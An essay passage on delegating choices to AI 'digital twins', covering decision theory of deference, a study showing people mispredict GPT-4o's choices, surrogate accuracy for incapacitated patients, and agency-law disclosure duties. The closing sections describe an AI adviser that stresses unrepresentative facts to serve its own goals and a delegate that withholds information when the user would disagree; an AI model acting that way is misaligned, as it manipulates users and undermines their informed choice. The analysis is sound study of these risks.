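Ana might trust the twin in this way about ingredients but not about her stomach, and the purchase depends on both. Suppose she accepts the twin's estimate that the store version has a 90% chance of working, which makes it worth 15 dollars. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that the coating will upset her stomach, which she would pay 30 dollars to avoid. The store version is then worth 15 − 0.4 × 30 = 3 dollars to her, and she wants the brand. Before she lets the twin choose for her, she has to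 trust its estimate of what each box is worth to her, as well as its knowledge of chemistry.

However, a person can defer to an adviser without agreeing with them. Herrmann and colleagues describe a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and an adviser whose estimate will be either 60% or 40%. The person thinks the adviser is far too cautious, and is sure that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. Someone will offer the person a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows yet. At 55 cents, the adviser would buy the ticket only when it is going to rain, but the person acting alone would never buy it. At 90 cents, neither would buy it. Whatever the price, the person does at least as well by letting the adviser decide.

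But the person could do even better by hearing the estimate before deciding. On hearing "60%", they would buy the ticket at 90 cents and gain 10 cents, which the adviser would have passed up. Ana may likewise have good reason to want the twin's opinion but decide for herself, if listening takes her little effort.

### When the values are slightly off as well

The theorem assumes that Ana and the twin have identical values, which no builder can guarantee. Herrmann and colleagues prove a second result for the case where the values may differ. Under some technical assumptions, a person should hand over every decision to an agent only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would bring the person's preferences into line with the agent's. This means that whenever the person would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too.

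In one example, a difference in values cancels out the benefit of better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it earns her 2 dollars on average. Before deciding for her, Bob learns one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he shared Alice's values, he would open the box unless he had ruled out the 8, and she would earn about 2.33 dollars on average. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 dollars more or 3 dollars less than Alice does, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens it when he shouldn't and sometimes leaves it when he should open it, and her average falls to about 1.92 dollars. That is less than the 2 dollars she would earn by opening the box herself, so she should make the decision even though Bob knows more.

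The answer would change with a smaller difference in values or better information. Herrmann and colleagues therefore recommend judging delegation separately for each kind of decision, by what the person can expect to gain or lose over the problems likely to come up. People already do this when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Ana would need to judge whether the twin is likely to choose better than she would when buying painkillers, or groceries generally.

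### What people expect a model to choose for them

To answer that question, Ana has to know roughly what the twin will do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict a model's choices. The researchers recruited 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants first made nine decisions for real money, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, had made in the same situations on behalf of a human user. They read the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned 100 tokens for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

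| Decision | People's own average | What they predicted | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens to bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Tokens to give a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
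| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by not cooperating.)

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what the model chose. For gifts to a stranger, it covered only about a fifth of the distance from the human average to the model's:

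(31.7 − 27.3) / (48.9 − 27.3) ≈ 0.20

That was the best result. The figure was between 0.08 and 0.17 in seven of the other decisions. In the remaining one, the bet of up to 100 tokens, people predicted that the model would bet slightly more than they did, but it bet much less.

Participants also expected the model to be like them personally. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that the model would give away about 3.5 more, even though everyone was predicting the same number. The pattern also appeared when participants predicted how the model would divide 200 tokens, a question they had not answered for themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. Participants who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices.

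He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict what fellow participants would choose. These participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as the first group had projected theirs onto the model. But their average predictions were much more accurate, because other people's choices were similar to their own.

GPT-4o had no information about any participant, so the experiment doesn't show how well Ana would predict a twin built from her own answers. The decisions also concerned risk, patience and generosity, and involved no gap in factual knowledge. Still, if she expects a delegate to choose as she would, she probably expects it to buy the brand. She could then agree to let it shop for her and be surprised by its first purchase, so her permission would be weak evidence that she accepts that purchase.

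He and his colleagues also show in a simple model that this mistake can make an improved AI system worse for its user. Suppose that the system's choice is always a distance *b* from the best one for the user, and that the loss is *b*². The user notices only half of this distance and so expects a loss of (*b*/2)². The user loses 1 on average by deciding without looking into the matter, and would lose even more by looking into it first. If *b* is 2.2, the user expects to lose 1.21 by delegating and so decides alone. If engineers reduce *b* to 1.8, the user expects to lose only 0.81, so they delegate and lose 3.24 instead of the 1 they lost on average by deciding alone.

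### How well people choose for patients

Doctors and families have long experience with delegates, because someone has to decide for patients who are unconscious or confused. In many countries this surrogate, often a close relative, must follow "substituted judgment", which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains as working out what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if able. The main alternative, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

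Substituted judgment resembles forecasting Ana's shopping, except that a patient who could decide would normally hear from a doctor first. The surrogate therefore has to imagine a patient who knows the diagnosis and the options. This answers Ana's first objection in advance but not her second, because the imagined patient might not believe the doctor.

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical cases and separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that these studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and compared 19,526 answers, mostly about treatments needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. A later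 review of studies on dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%.

High agreement can come from choices that nearly everyone makes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered four stroke scenarios. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted that 195 would. If the predictions had been shuffled among the patients, they would still have been right about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951). The kappa statistic measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the surrogates used:

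(0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

In the scenario where patients chose between the drug and a type of clinical trial, surrogates were right only about half the time, and kappa was −0.02.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and describes surrogates in general as no more reliable than chance. That is roughly true of how well surrogates in the stroke study distinguished patients who wanted the drug from those who didn't. It matters less to a patient who wanted the drug and would have received it. A delegate that always makes the popular choice can serve most people well, but it will fail the few who wanted something else.

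### Whether surrogates get the values or the beliefs wrong

A surrogate who predicts wrongly may have misjudged what the patient cares about or what he believes. Suppose a patient would want a ventilator if the chance of recovery were at least 30%, but thinks it is only 20%. One daughter predicts that he would accept the ventilator because she thinks he would accept a chance as low as 10%. Another knows his threshold but assumes he thinks the chance is 40%. They make the same wrong prediction, so a study that records only their answers can't show which mistake each one made. If the question stated that the chance was 20%, and everyone believed it, the second daughter would correct her prediction and the first would not.

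Patients and surrogates in these studies consider the same scenarios, so a surrogate's extra medical facts are probably not the main cause of the errors. Patients and surrogates may still imagine different things when they read about a coma or a ventilator. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests another cause. The surrogates in that study believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Differences in how willing people are to take risks may have caused some of their errors.

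Talking about treatment beforehand might help, but the evidence is mixed. The dementia review covers one study of 60 pairs in which surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who had not. This suggests that knowing the patient's values helps, although a patient who talks about values may also reveal a belief, such as that people never wake from comas. *I Wish I Knew* cites other research in which earlier conversations didn't significantly improve accuracy and only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know, so such conversations may give surrogates unwarranted confidence.

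According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. This software would use large surveys to estimate what a patient would want from characteristics such as age, religion and education. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that this threatens patients' autonomy, because the decision would rest on what similar people want and not on the patient's own values. A variant of Ana's third objection also applies, since a patient might agree with the treatment and still resent that a formula chose it because of their age and religion.

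In response, other researchers proposed a "personalised" predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writing and records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, by the proposal's defenders, compares it to a "digital psychological twin" but treats it as something still to be developed. P4 would need to do better than the twins in Peng and colleagues' mega-study, which were barely more accurate with hundreds of a person's answers than with a few demographic facts. Even a perfect record of a person's past wishes could mislead, because about 30% of patients change their treatment preferences unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

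A P4 would also have a language model's medical knowledge. If a patient had always refused ventilators because he wrongly thought that nobody comes off them, the P4 might predict that he would accept one. That prediction would be wrong if the task is to repeat his past answer, but it might be right if the task is to work out what he would say after talking with his doctor. Anyone testing a P4 therefore has to decide which answer counts as right before comparing its predictions with what patients have said.

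### Acting on a fact the person lacks

The twin could buy the brand because Ana believes it is best, or buy the store version because of what the twin knows. Since Ana, unlike an unconscious patient, can answer questions, the twin could also tell her about the ingredient and ask which she wants.

Buying the brand respects her judgement, will never surprise her, and protects her when her doubts rest on something the twin doesn't know. But if she later finds out that the twin had the fact and let her spend the extra 6 dollars, she may reasonably complain that it didn't tell her. Buying the store version without asking saves her the money and the interruption. This works well if she would accept the purchase once she heard the reason, but badly if she has either of the other two objections.

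The law that governs human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, favours telling Ana about the ingredient. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, agents must make a reasonable effort to give clients facts that the clients would want or that matter to the agents' duties. They must also interpret instructions as the client would reasonably mean them, ask for clarification in some circumstances, and follow lawful instructions. So if Ana hears about the ingredient and still wants the brand, an agent under these rules should buy the brand.

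The Restatement treats computer programs as their users' tools, not as agents, so these duties don't bind Ana's twin. Kolt uses them as a guide to designing and regulating systems such as Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 to carry out online tasks like ordering groceries. The duties are hard to apply to a model because a human agent's duty covers what the agent knows or should know, and researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows". A model that has learned thousands of facts about painkillers also needs a way to pick out the one Ana would want to hear.

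### The cost of asking

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having a delegate. If Ana makes 50 purchases a month and values the attention each question takes at 50 cents, answering them all would take 25 dollars' worth of her attention a month. It would make sense for the twin to ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption.

That rule has an awkward consequence when the twin applies it using its own beliefs. Take the earlier case where the twin thinks there is a 10% chance that the coating upsets Ana's stomach, so buying the store version without asking is worth 12 dollars on average. Suppose that it tells her about the ingredient and asks, and that she believes the fact with probability *q*. She chooses the brand, worth 9, if the coating is a problem or if she doesn't believe the fact. Otherwise she chooses the store version, worth 15. By the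 twin's beliefs, asking is worth

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × [15q + 9(1 − q)] = 9 + 5.4q

If *q* is 0.8, this comes to $13.32, so asking is worthwhile if it costs her less than $1.32. If *q* is below about 0.56, asking is worth less than $12, and the twin does better by its own beliefs if it says nothing. But she is most likely to reject those purchases when she finds out, so a delegate that asked only when it expected the answer to help would tend to keep quiet when she disagreed with it most. This is a good argument for making disclosure a duty instead of leaving it to the delegate's calculation.

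The twin can sometimes tell Ana about a substitution after the purchase. For a cheap item that she can return, it could buy the store version and note on the receipt, "Same active ingredient as your usual brand, 6 dollars less. Tap to swap." She loses little if she disagrees. For a medicine that she will take tonight, or a flight that she can't cancel, the twin should ask first.

She could also apply local deference by giving the twin standing permission for a narrow class of decisions, such as replacing any painkiller with a cheaper one that has the same ingredient and that she has taken before without trouble. Because people predicted GPT-4o's choices so badly, the twin should show her a few purchases it would make under the permission before she agrees. She might take "Buy whatever is best for me" to mean the brand, while the twin takes it to mean the store version.

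Even a delegate that always discloses can influence what the person decides by choosing which facts to mention. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI adviser that knows things its user doesn't, where every exchange has a cost and the user makes the final choice. Such an adviser may best serve its own goals by seeming helpful during the conversation, which can lead it to stress an option's surprising features even when they aren't representative. In one of the paper's examples, a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that gives only accurate information. If Ana's twin told her that the two painkillers share an active ingredient but left out that their coatings differ, she might agree to a purchase she would have refused if she had known both facts.
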